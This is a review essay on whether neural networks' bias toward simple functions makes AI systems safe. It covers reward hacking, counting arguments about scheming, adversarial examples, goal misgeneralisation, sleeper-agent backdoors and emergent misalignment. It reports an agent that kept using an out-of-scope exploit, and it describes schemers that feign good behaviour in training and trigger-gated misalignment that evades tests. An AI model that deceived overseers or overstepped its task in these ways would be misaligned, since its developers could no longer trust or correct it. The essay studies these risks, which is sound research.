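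This reply shows that the question has a definite answer, but nobody has characterised the language of a large model well enough to find it. The invariance theorem doesn't settle the question either, because it applies only to universal languages, and a network of fixed size can't run every program.

A model trained on human writing presumably already has ways to represent tests, dates and deception, so an exception that involves them might add little complexity when the model is trained further. Measurements on untrained networks with seven yes/no inputs can't show how much it would add.

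### Systems that search for the exception

A failure in one state out of a million, which may seem tolerable if states come up at random, can become likely when an agent optimises g, because the agent looks for the states that g ranks highest. Suppose that one state in a million is catastrophic and that g ranks it first. An agent that considers N random states and brings about the one that g ranks highest has a one in a million chance of causing the catastrophe when N = 1, a 63 per cent chance when N is a million, and a 99.995 per cent chance when N is ten million.

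Yao likewise defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a capable system with misaligned objectives will seek out edge cases. This is a good reason not to rely on catastrophic states being rare. But it doesn't make training any more likely to have produced a g with a spike, and search can find a spike only if g has one. Cross and colleagues also define catastrophe for unlimited optimising power, while real search is limited. For example, a search that follows the slope of g can't detect a narrow spike until it lands on it.

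Cross and colleagues suggest limiting optimisation with designs such as quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from some top fraction of its options instead of taking the best one. If it picks from the top 1 per cent of states, it has a one in 10,000 chance of picking a one-in-a-million spike, however high the spike ranks under g. But the agent usually misses the best states too.

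There is some evidence that optimisation exposes errors in functions that training has actually produced. Großmann cites a 2023 study in which Gao and colleagues found that optimising harder against a proxy first improved and then reduced performance on a more reliable measure. He also describes a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which the evaluator METR classed as misalignment. One agent wrote that the exploit was outside the intended scope, but continued because the task was otherwise impossible. Neither case involved a function as bad as the catastrophic proxies, but we can learn more about trained systems from these cases than from an existence proof.

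Optimisation can also magnify broad, simple errors. Cross and colleagues consider agents that care about everything people care about but give those things different weights. Suppose people value a restaurant's results at 2s + m, where s is customer satisfaction and m is the number of meals, in suitable units. The agent values them at s + 2m, and the budget allows any combination with s + m ≤ 1. The agent chooses m = 1 and s = 0, giving up satisfaction entirely. People value this result at 1, half of the best possible score.

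The agent's function is as simple and smooth as the human one, so neither simplicity bias nor the frequency principle gives a reason to expect training to avoid it. How bad the outcome can get depends on the efficient combinations, in which nothing can improve without something else getting worse. When the set of feasible combinations is bounded, a proxy of this kind can hold human value at or below some level η in the limit only if at least one efficient combination is worth η or less to people. A complete catastrophe requires an unusually shaped set of feasible combinations.

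### Reward functions that disagree

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves a result that covers nearly all proxies. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high total reward. Two reward functions are "hackable" if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. When every policy is available, including those that choose at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them rates all policies equally.

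Suppose a robot cleans two rooms. The true reward is 1 for each room, while the proxy gives 1 for the first and 0.9 for the second. If the robot becomes 10 percentage points more likely to clean the first room and 10.5 points less likely to clean the second, the expected proxy reward rises by 0.0055 but the expected true reward falls by 0.005, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the robot must either always or never clean each room, it has only four policies, and the two rewards never rank any two of them in opposite orders. In both cases, cleaning both rooms maximises both the proxy and the true reward.

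The theorem concerns policies in an environment with finitely many states and actions. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open region, including the set of all nearly optimal policies. But it doesn't describe which policies training passes through, or how much true reward the agent loses. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable pair of reward functions need not lead to hacking in practice. They also proved that for any finite set of policies there are unhackable pairs that are neither equivalent nor trivial. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition that rules out some degenerate sets. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a set of two policies, the best one under its learned reward and a reference policy, and proves that the learned and true rewards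 are unhackable on that set.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the general result to agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment. Nearly every such model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, but the disagreement is limited in size. Let δ be the largest error in the model's transition probabilities for any state and action, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. Suppose one policy has the higher expected total reward under the model and another has the higher expected total reward in reality. With an effective planning horizon of 10 steps, the two margins cannot both exceed about 100δ. If δ is 0.0001, this limit is 0.01 out of a possible total reward of 10. With the same δ and a horizon of 100 steps, it is about 1 out of 100. These limits hold because δ bounds the error everywhere, whereas the test that the spike passes bounds only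 how often large errors occur.

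## Counting arguments about the goals of AI systems

Some researchers count possible goals to estimate how likely training is to produce a dangerous AI system. They are mainly worried about scheming, in which a system behaves well during training to gain power later. They argue that a huge range of goals would give a system a reason to scheme, while only a few would make it behave well for honest reasons, so training will probably produce a schemer.

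### The strict and hazy versions

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, sets out the argument in detail. He imagines a system that earns reward by collecting gold coins during an episode, which is roughly the stretch of time over which training pushes the system to do well. Four kinds of system would earn a high reward:

- one that wants gold coins in the episode, as its developers intended
- one that wants something else that nearly always goes along with collecting coins
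- one that wants the reward itself
- a schemer, which wants something beyond the episode, such as as many paperclips as possible over all time, and collects coins because doing well in training will help it gain power

The counting argument then has four steps:

1. The three kinds of non-schemer need fairly specific goals.
2. A schemer can have a very wide range of long-term goals, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue them.
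3. In this sense, more schemers than non-schemers do well in training.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls the direct inference from step 3 to step 4 the strict counting argument. He doesn't rely on it, because it treats each model as equally likely. He compares it to guessing where Bob had dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. The ratio is somewhat relevant, but it may hardly matter if Bob prefers Mexican food.

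Training might easily overcome even enormous odds in favour of scheming. Suppose there are 2^100 scheming goals for every other goal that does well in training. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to offset that ratio, and Carlsmith notes that a large training run may take more than a million. But the steps help only if they favour non-schemers. If both kinds of system earn exactly the same reward and nothing else in training favours either one, the odds could stay the same however many steps there are.

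Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument:

1. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, assuming that scheming is a good strategy for pursuing long-term goals.
2. So, unless there is some strong further reason to think that training won't produce a schemer, the possibility deserves substantial weight.

He admits that this version is "unprincipled and informal". The number of goals that could lead to scheming only helps to make it a plausible hypothesis. He wouldn't give similar weight to the idea that a system does well in training because it wants its developers to get a pay rise, since that requires one particular goal. Considering all the arguments, he put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent. This estimate was for a goal-directed system somewhat above human level that understands its own situation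 and has learned varied, long, real-world tasks through the standard methods of the time.

### The same reasoning predicts overfitting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), an essay for the blog AI Optimists. To generalise, a network has to compute a fairly specific function. A network that overfits, fitting its training examples but failing on new ones, can do almost anything on the new ones. More networks therefore overfit than generalise, so by this reasoning we should expect SGD to produce one that overfits.

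They apply this to a 2022 experiment in which Caballero and colleagues trained a network to add two four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. There are 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit those examples. Only about one in 10^185,000,000 of these functions gets at least half of the other pairs right, yet the trained network generalised.

A network of ordinary size can compute bad functions, even if it can't compute most of these functions because each takes about 179 megabytes to specify. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on a separate set of images. These networks fitted nearly all the training images but got less than 53 per cent of the test images right, where guessing would get 50 per cent. They were close, in weight space, to a network that ordinary SGD had found, which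 got 98.5 per cent right.

The parody refutes the strict argument's inference from numbers to probability. It is weaker as evidence that training avoids schemers, because training on more data rules out overfitted networks, which get new examples wrong, but may not rule out schemers. A competent schemer gets every example right until it has a good opportunity to take power, so it could fit any amount of ordinary training data.

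### Indifference and the no-free-lunch theorem

Belrose and Pope trace both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. This rule gives conflicting probabilities depending on how we divide up the outcomes. In an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. The probability that a cube's side is at most half a metre is 1/2 if all lengths are equally likely, 1/4 if all face areas are, and 1/8 if all volumes are.

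Scheming has the same problem, because its probability depends on how we divide the possibilities. If the two possibilities are "schemer" and "non-schemer", the principle makes the probability of scheming 1/2. If we treat Carlsmith's four kinds of system as equally likely, it is 1/4. If we count individual goals, it may be close to 1.

The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes applying the principle of indifference only to the variables that explain the others. This might rescue the argument if an AI system had a separate "goal slot" that determined everything it did. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such systems, and think that talk of goals is mostly a way of summarising behaviour. Carlsmith replies that explicit goals explain a good deal of human behaviour, as when people buy a ticket to New York because they want to go there. Belrose later clarified that the essay wasn't meant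 to deny that some AI systems will have goals in this ordinary sense. Even if they do, the counting argument still needs a reason to treat the possible goals as equally likely.

The no-free-lunch theorems also give all functions equal weight. David Wolpert and William Macready proved that any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. The earlier truth table, in which a learner sees 64 of the 128 rows, illustrates a version for learning. For each unseen row, exactly half of the 2^64 functions that fit the data output "yes", so any prediction is right for half of them. Averaged over all these functions, every learner therefore gets 50 per cent of the unseen rows right. A learner biased towards functions that depend on few inputs does better when the correct function is one of them, and worse on average over the rest.

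The theorem averages over the problems a learner might face, while a counting argument averages over the functions the learner might return. Learning is impossible if either distribution is uniform. The theorem is true because uniformity is one of its explicit assumptions, but it has little bearing on practice, where problems have a lot of structure.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares both to the creationist argument that evolution could never have found a working protein among so many useless ones. Iris van Rooij and coauthors similarly argued in a 2024 paper that no system can learn human-like conversation from data, because a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10^270 possible situations. Gyges points out that this reasoning would also rule out a phone's autocorrect.

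Gyges finds the same pattern in the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of the view that AI will probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky stresses how large the space of possible minds is, since a trillion bits can describe about 2^1,000,000,000,000 of them. With so many possible minds, it is easy to believe that at least one has almost any given goal, but that doesn't make any of them likely. Gyges adds that developers begin with human data and earlier AI systems, so they search near things they already know. This is a good reason to reject the assumption that every possible mind is equally likely, but it doesn't show that the search will produce a safe one, and Gyges accepts that careless developers could cause a disaster.

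### Turner's theorems about power

The alignment researcher Alex Turner made a similar criticism of the counting argument in 2024 and applied it to his own theorems. He and his colleagues had proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which they interpreted as a form of seeking power.

For example, suppose a robot has a left button that shuts it down and a right button that lets it choose between three other outcomes. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four outcomes, and 18 of them put the highest reward behind the right button. So the best policy avoids shutdown for three quarters of the reward functions. With 99 outcomes behind the right button, the best policy would avoid shutdown for 99 per cent of the reward functions.

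Turner now calls this an irrelevant counting argument. Developers don't choose reward functions at random, and the theorem applies to policies that maximise reward, which training may not produce. In the reinforcement learning algorithms people actually use, the reward controls how strongly each action changes the weights, which doesn't imply that the trained system will seek reward. He thinks a better argument for scheming would compare the volumes of weight space that lead to scheming and to other behaviour.

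The theorem lends some support to step 2 of Carlsmith's argument, since it shows that many different goals can give an optimal agent a reason to seek power. It doesn't support step 4, which is about the goals that training produces. Turner thinks pretraining followed by light training on human feedback is unlikely to produce a schemer, but he still worries about people deliberately turning AI systems into agents and giving them large projects.

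### Replies to the overfitting analogy

Carlsmith grants that hazy reasoning would have given substantial weight to overfitting, and says that this would have been reasonable before anyone had run the experiments. A counting argument that failed for overfitting might still be the best available guide to scheming. For example, if Bob's town has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, we might expect him to see a film. If he played golf instead, we were wrong, but we have learned very little about where he eats.

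According to Carlsmith, the evidence would count against scheming if it revealed some property X that training favours and schemers lack. If X is "behaves the same way in training and afterwards", a schemer may have it, because it pursues the same goal throughout. If X is simplicity, we need to know whether schemers are simpler than the alternatives. With this reply, Carlsmith saves the hazy argument from outright refutation but concedes that evidence about training could easily outweigh the count.

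Another reply is that networks avoid overfitting only because people spent years finding methods that prevent it, and that we should worry about scheming because nobody has yet done the same for it. Better methods do help. In the experiments by Das and colleagues, a well-tuned training recipe did far better than plain SGD. But even plain SGD from large starting weights classified 58.6 per cent of the test images correctly. A uniform draw from all the functions that fit the data would get roughly 10 per cent, the same as guessing among ten classes. Much of the difference between networks and random functions was therefore there without good methods.

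The reply is stronger as a point about feedback. Developers can detect overfitting by testing a network on new examples, then try another training method. But if a schemer recognises the tests and behaves well on them, the same process could lead developers to choose methods that only hide the scheming.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agrees that counting functions is a mistake. He says one should count programs, because many more programs compute a simple function than a complex one. We can take the shortest program for a function and add useless code in a vast number of ways.

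Suppose a memory holds 8 million bits and a table of the training data takes up half of it. The other 4 million bits can have any values, so 2^4,000,000 programs memorise the data. If a simple rule that fits the same data takes 1,000 bits, it leaves 7,999,000 bits free, so 2^7,999,000 programs implement it. A program drawn at random from those that fit the data will almost certainly follow the rule. Counting programs therefore predicts that networks generalise, so the parody of the counting argument fails.

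This amounts to using a simplicity prior, so each extra bit needed to specify a function halves its probability. Whether schemers are then more probable overall depends on how many more bits their goals take than the intended goal. In the table, the intended goal takes 40 bits and has 2^30 rivals, or about a billion.

| Bits for each rival | Total probability of the rivals, relative to the intended goal |
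|---|---|
| 80 | 1/1,024 |
| 50 | 1,048,576 |
| 75 | 1/32 |

If the intended goal takes 40 bits to specify and each of its 2^30 (about a billion) rivals takes 80, weighting by simplicity reverses the count, and the rivals together are much less probable than the intended goal. If each rival takes 50 bits, it is 1,024 times less probable than the intended goal, but the rivals together are far more probable. Because there are 2^30 rivals, they are together more probable whenever each takes fewer than 30 extra bits.

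Functions that overfit are like the rivals that take 80 bits, because they have to store arbitrary answers. Hubinger thinks schemers may be more like the rivals that take 50 bits, since a system could have any of a great many simple goals and still behave the same way during training. The last row adds 25 bits to each 50-bit rival for the machinery of scheming, such as working out when to behave and when to defect, and this is enough to make the intended goal more probable again.

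In a discussion of the essay after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, one participant argued against adding these bits. Random networks can't plan or deceive, but an argument about powerful AI already assumes that training has produced those abilities. A system that can plan needs only the wrong goal to become a schemer. The participant accepted that scheming takes extra computation, because the system has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. Program length doesn't measure this extra computation, and Carlsmith guesses that it outweighs any advantage schemers get from simpler goals.

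Another participant asked what counting contributes once we weight by simplicity. The probability of a class still depends on the number of its members, but also on the weight of each one. For example, if a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. The counting argument can still be made, but the number of goals alone no longer supports any conclusion.

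Belrose objects that program length doesn't measure what is simple for a network, and would be "shocked" if simplicity for a network had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. An argument about programs concerns an idealised learner that nobody can build, so Belrose asks for an argument based on how real networks behave, for example one using the Gaussian process that approximates wide random networks. Hubinger says he would be happy to count weight settings directly, but that researchers don't understand them well enough. He also says that most of his hope about the biases of networks comes from the fact that they are unlike a pure preference for short programs.

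Belrose is right that having a short program is different from being simple for a network. Parity and copying, for example, have very short programs, but many networks do poorly on them. Saying the two are unconnected goes too far, though, since the functions that random networks computed most often in experiments were also highly compressible. Program length is a rough guide to what is simple for a network, but it is too rough to rely on when a few dozen bits can reverse the answer.

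### How much simpler a scheming goal could be

The simplicity argument for scheming is that training can give a schemer whichever long-term goal is simplest, while an honest system needs a particular goal that may be complex. Carlsmith thinks any advantage in simplicity is probably very small. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1 per cent of them to represent 10,000 concepts such as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. A schemer couldn't save even that much, since it has to understand what its developers want to be able to pretend to want it.

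A simpler goal would need fewer parameters only for connecting a concept to the system's motivation. Carlsmith imagines a model with 2^50 concepts, each with its own 50-bit label. If each bit takes one parameter, pointing to the intended goal uses at most about 50 more parameters than pointing to the simplest one, which is one part in 20 billion of the model.

Whether 50 parameters is a small number depends on why simplicity matters. If simple goals help only by leaving more parameters free for other tasks, as Carlsmith finds most plausible, the saving is negligible. But if every extra bit halves the probability of a goal, a 50-bit difference changes the odds by a factor of about 10^15. Carlsmith doesn't assume that training has such a strong bias toward simplicity, and the answer would also depend on the "programming language" that a network's architecture provides.

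A strong preference for simple goals would also have some odd consequences. If "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, training a system to get gold coins should produce one that wants hydrogen. Carlsmith is sceptical of this. One could reply that concepts that matter during training become simpler for the network to use, but this would help the intended goal at least as much. Also, many schemers would behave well to protect their goals from change, and they would have less reason to do so if training kept simplifying those goals after the scheming started.

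Belrose and Pope think the known biases of networks count against scheming, partly because deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming requires. This argument is less convincing for models that write out their reasoning, because they can spread a long chain over many steps.

They also appeal to the frequency principle, because a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could escape. But the principle is little evidence against a function with one rare, drastic exception. A large model may also have an internal representation of whether it is being tested. A switch that depends on this representation could be very simple for the network, even if it looks abrupt as a function of the input text.

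### Comparing goals inside a network

The answer depends on how complex the intended goal is for a real network, compared with all the alternative goals combined. For systems too weak to scheme, the evidence is encouraging. In a 2023 study by Langosco and colleagues, an agent in a video game had learned to run to the right instead of seeking a coin, and moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training levels was enough to correct this. Astronomically many stranger rules would also have fitted those levels, so seeking the coin must have been fairly simple for the network. A system capable of scheming would do well on the altered levels whatever its goal, so its success there would not show that it had the intended one.

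In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave on a certain cue, then gave them ordinary safety training to test whether it would remove deceptive reasoning that was already present. The deceptive reasoning disappeared from small models but persisted in large ones. This is evidence against the idea that training will automatically remove deception because it is complicated. Critics replied that the experimenters had trained the deception in themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how often it would arise naturally.

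Scherlis and Belrose's estimates of volume in weight space come closer to the right comparison. Their poisoned classifier had a smaller volume than the normal one, and if the same were true of schemers, that would be evidence that training is less likely to produce them. But the classifier had learned to get particular images wrong, which may take many more bits than a coherent long-term goal. And even if one bad network has a small volume, the total volume of all the bad ones could still be large.

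The argument over which space to count in continued in an online debate in May 2026. One side held that friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any reasonable space of minds, so only very specific information could make them likely. The other side replied that natural selection finds legs easily, even though most of the possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse presumably produce one without legs. Both sides agreed that the outcome depends mostly on the details of training. Training on human text and human feedback supplies a lot of specific information, but it isn't clear how much of it distinguishes an honest system from one that has only learned to appear honest.

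A direct test would be to train some copies of a pretrained model to pursue the intended goal and others to scheme, then compare the volumes of the two groups. Current methods are not nearly accurate enough for this. The result in the table above depends on a few dozen bits, while Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for Pythia 31M is about 1.2 billion bits, with an unknown error.

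## Simple functions that fail

A bias towards simple functions makes a network safer only if the simple functions that fit its training data are safe. In several well-documented kinds of failure, the function that fails is simpler than the one the developers wanted, so the bias makes the failure more likely.

### A fragile linear classifier

Linear classifiers are among the simplest functions. Suppose one has 10,000 independent inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. It multiplies each input by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and outputs "yes" if the sum is positive. The variance of the sum is 10,000 × 0.01² = 1, so its standard deviation is also 1.

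Suppose every input shifts by 0.02 in whichever direction lowers the score. Each shift is only a fiftieth of that input's standard deviation, but together they lower the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, or two standard deviations of the score. About 95 per cent of the "yes" answers become "no".

If the directions of the shifts were random, they would mostly cancel and typically move the score by only 0.02. The classifier therefore handles random noise very well but is easily fooled by an opponent who coordinates the shifts. With n inputs and weights of size 1/√n, coordinated shifts of size δ move the score by δ√n, so the classifier becomes easier to fool as the number of inputs grows. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this effect as the explanation for adversarial examples in deep networks, which often behave almost linearly near any given input.

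The score has only one linear region, so having few regions is no protection against this kind of failure.

### Relying on the simplest feature

A classifier that relies on a single feature can be just as fragile. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data sets in which several features each determine the correct answer but differ in simplicity. In one, each example has 50 numbers. The first is at least 0.1 for a "yes" and at most −0.1 for a "no", so one threshold separates the two. Each of the other 49 also determines the answer, but its "yes" and "no" values alternate across five bands, so a classifier needs four thresholds to separate them.

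A network could use all 50 numbers, so that an opponent would have to change many of them to alter its answer. The trained networks used only the first. Shuffling the other 49 among the examples didn't change their answers, while shuffling the first reduced their accuracy to chance. This happened with fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and even with 249 complex features beside the simple one. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the networks learned the complex ones perfectly.

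The researchers found the same with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class paired the digit 0 with cars, and the other paired the digit 1 with trucks. Four large image classifiers relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4 per cent accuracy from the photographs alone. When the researchers looked for a single small change that would fool a network on many images, 99.3 per cent of that change fell on the digit.

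The preference for simple features can also reduce ordinary accuracy. In another experiment, the simple feature predicted the correct label for only 95 per cent of examples, while each complex feature always predicted it. The networks relied on the simple feature anyway and classified about 95 per cent of the test examples correctly. Training on deliberately altered examples made the networks somewhat more robust, but they still did not use the complex features.

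These data sets are artificial, and the researchers only conjecture that the results hold more widely. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers use such data because there is no general definition of a "feature". They propose a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer.

### Robust networks that training misses

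Theorists have proved that gradient training can end at a fragile network even when an equally accurate robust one exists. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, under four main conditions:

- Training follows gradient flow on one of two standard losses and reaches a low loss.
- Each training input is a list of d numbers, treated as an arrow of length √d, and the arrows are nearly at right angles to one another.
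- The number of examples, m, is at most roughly d, and smaller if the angles are further from right angles.
- Each of the two classes has at least a fixed share of the examples.

The weights then approach, in direction, a solution to the first-order conditions for classifying every example by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights. Vardi and colleagues proved that, for every such solution, a single vector of length at most proportional to √(d/m) flips the network's answer on every training example when it is subtracted from the examples of one class and added to those of the other. But a network with one hidden unit for each example gives the same correct answers and withstands changes of length proportional to √d.

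*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended this result to new examples and much larger training sets. The data come from k clusters, each with one label, whose centres are nearly at right angles to each other. The trained network classifies new examples accurately, but a change to the inputs of length proportional to √(d/k) flips nearly all its answers. This is true for networks of any width.

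For example, suppose the data form 100 very tight clusters in 10,000 dimensions, whose centres are vectors of length 100 at right angles to each other. Any two centres are about 141 apart, so a classifier could withstand changes of length up to about 70. A linear classifier that adds up the centres, with a plus sign for "yes" clusters and a minus sign for "no" clusters, also labels every cluster correctly. But a change of length just over 10 can flip its answers, because it is sensitive to the directions of all 100 clusters at once. Frei and colleagues show that the trained ReLU networks share this weakness.

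These theorems include a premise about training, so they supply the step from generic functions to trained networks that Yao's argument lacks. When their conditions hold, the trained network will be fragile. But the fragility comes from which of the accurate networks training tends to find, and small changes to training can change that.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging* that when gradient descent starts from small weights on similar data, each hidden unit learns an average of cluster centres. They also proved that if the training labels identify the individual cluster instead of just the class, the network learns the centres separately and becomes as robust as possible, up to a constant factor. More detailed labels also improved robustness in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

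In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) instead changed the activation function so that each unit responds much more weakly to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights. In the example above, their theory predicts that the change needed to fool the network rises from about 10 to about 70. The prediction depends partly on a conjecture about where training ends, which their experiments support.

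### Whether the tasks are unstable

Yao calls adversarial examples "empirical proof" that the functions needed for real tasks are themselves full of instabilities, which any useful model has to learn.

But a changed image counts as an adversarial example only if the correct answer stays the same while the model's answer changes. Each adversarial example is therefore evidence that the correct function is stable at that point and the model is not. The clusters are a counterexample to Yao's inference, because the task is stable out to a distance of about 70 but training produces a network that fails at a much shorter distance.

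Common image data sets also have well-separated classes. In 2020, Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found that any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Robustness tests on these images usually allow changes of up to 0.031. A classifier that gave every image the label of the nearest image in the data set would therefore label all the images in the data set correctly, even after changes three times as large as the tests allow.

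This proves that an accurate and robust function exists for those images, but it doesn't prove that training can find one. Copying the label of the nearest training image is a poor way to classify new photographs.

Human performance is further evidence that the tasks are mostly stable. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that kept about 74 per cent accuracy under attack, a record at the time, while the best classifiers got nearly 100 per cent of unaltered images right. They then showed people the altered images that had fooled their model, and estimated that human accuracy under the same attack would be about 90 per cent. It fell short of 100 per cent because some altered images no longer matched their original labels, so Yao's claim may be true of a small share of these images. Separate theorems limit how robust any classifier can be on some kinds of data,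 but adversarial examples alone don't show that a given task involves such data.

Yao also states that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable. Bartoldson and colleagues found in experiments that robustness rose slowly with scale when they trained models for it, and they predicted that it would level off near 90 per cent.

Yao is right that the weakness is widespread and persistent. In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues tested 12 recent defences for language models and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although the developers of most of these defences had reported that attacks succeeded at rates near zero. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, though experts needed much longer to do so for some newer models. In 2026, Marty and colleagues still describe neural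 networks as vulnerable.

### Shortcuts and unintended goals

Simple functions can also fail without an opponent when they rely on a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the correct answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. For example, a network can learn to tell water birds from land birds by the background, since water birds usually appear in front of water, and then misclassify a duck in a field. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that, even without an obvious shortcut, simplicity bias can make a model perform worse on one group than another because that group's examples are more complex for the model, even when the data contain both groups equally.

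An agent that learns a shortcut can appear to be pursuing it as a goal. Langosco and colleagues trained a video-game agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and running to the right earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. Running right is probably the simpler rule for a network, because it doesn't require recognising the coin.

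In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define this kind of failure as one where a system in a new setting is still capable of the intended task but behaves in a way that fits some other goal. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally.

In one of their examples, an agent earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and trained beside a partner that always visited them in that order. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that used the wrong order. The agent kept following it and was penalised repeatedly, although it could observe the penalties. Its competence made the result worse than moving at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

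Another agent had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained for only 25 steps at a time, with monsters nearly always around, and it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Training for 100 steps at a time fixed the problem.

The researchers found a similar failure in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten examples of evaluating an expression with exactly two unknown variables, whose values it had to ask for. When they then gave it "6 + 2", it tended to ask "What's 6?" before answering.

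Simplicity bias may not have caused all of these failures. The researchers attribute the outcome to the model's biases and to random effects such as the starting weights, and they don't measure how complex the competing rules are.

### How much data it takes

More varied data corrected the agent with the shields, and moving a few coins corrected the agent that ran right. Marty and colleagues propose an account of when more data moves a learner away from a shortcut, which treats learning as compression. To send someone the labels of N examples, we can first send a rule and then the information needed to correct its predictions. The total length is L + cN bits, where L is the length of the rule and c is the average number of correction bits per label. The best compressor chooses the rule with the smallest total.

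This example uses invented numbers for the bird classifier. The third rule uses small details to identify where a photograph was taken and predicts the birds common there. It is the most accurate rule for places in the training data but can fail in new ones.

| Rule | Bits for the rule | Further bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 100 | 0.50 |
| Shape of the bird | 1,100 | 0.30 |
| Shape and location | 11,100 | 0.25 |

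With fewer than 5,000 examples, the background gives the shortest total. Between 5,000 and 200,000, the shape of the bird does. Above 200,000, the more complex rule does, because the 0.05 bits it saves per label outweigh its added length, so extra data makes the learner less reliable in new places. Simplicity bias is therefore harmful below 5,000 examples and protective between 5,000 and 200,000.

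Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. They added colour to the digits as the simple shortcut, and watermarks as a complex clue that was useful only in familiar settings. To estimate L for each feature, they trained networks on data in which only that feature was informative and measured how quickly the networks learned it. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed amounts of data at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976.

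This result supports a theory of simplicity bias, but "simple" here means quick for that kind of network to learn, so the theory doesn't predict from first principles which features will be simple. The theory also treats the features as separate alternatives, while real networks shift between them gradually and can combine them.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make a related argument about alignment. They compare a complex solution that does what the developers intended with a simpler one that does so on most training inputs. In Watanabe's theory, a Bayesian learner with n examples favours the simpler solution as long as

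n / ln n < Δλ / Δℓ

where Δλ is the difference between the two learning coefficients and Δℓ is the difference in average loss. If Δλ is 50 and Δℓ is 0.001, the simpler solution wins until n reaches about 670,000. Gradient training may not follow the same formula, though it has shown a similar order of learning in small transformers.

The formula also shows that more data will not help if the simpler solution behaves exactly as intended on every kind of training input. Δℓ is then zero, and the learner favours that solution however many examples it is trained on. This applies to the coin that always lies on the right and to a schemer that behaves perfectly throughout training.

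Changing the mix of training data may weaken the preference for simple features. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models with up to 2.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They used a smaller model to find the examples it learned slowly, then added copies or variations of those examples to the training data. Accuracy rose by up to 18 per cent in relative terms. They attribute the gain to a weaker simplicity bias, meaning that the model learns easy and hard features at more even speeds. However, their mathematical analysis covers only a simplified transformer, and training more on hard problems could raise accuracy for other reasons.

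### Emergent misalignment

Simple solutions may also explain a surprising failure of language models. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code, without mentioning the flaws. Nothing in the examples concerned ethics or attitudes to humans. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as proposing that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

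Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't become misaligned. Neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a security class, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain the effect. Another model was trained to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. It gave misaligned answers to the eight questions about half the time with the trigger and almost never without it, so tests that didn't include the trigger would have missed the problem.

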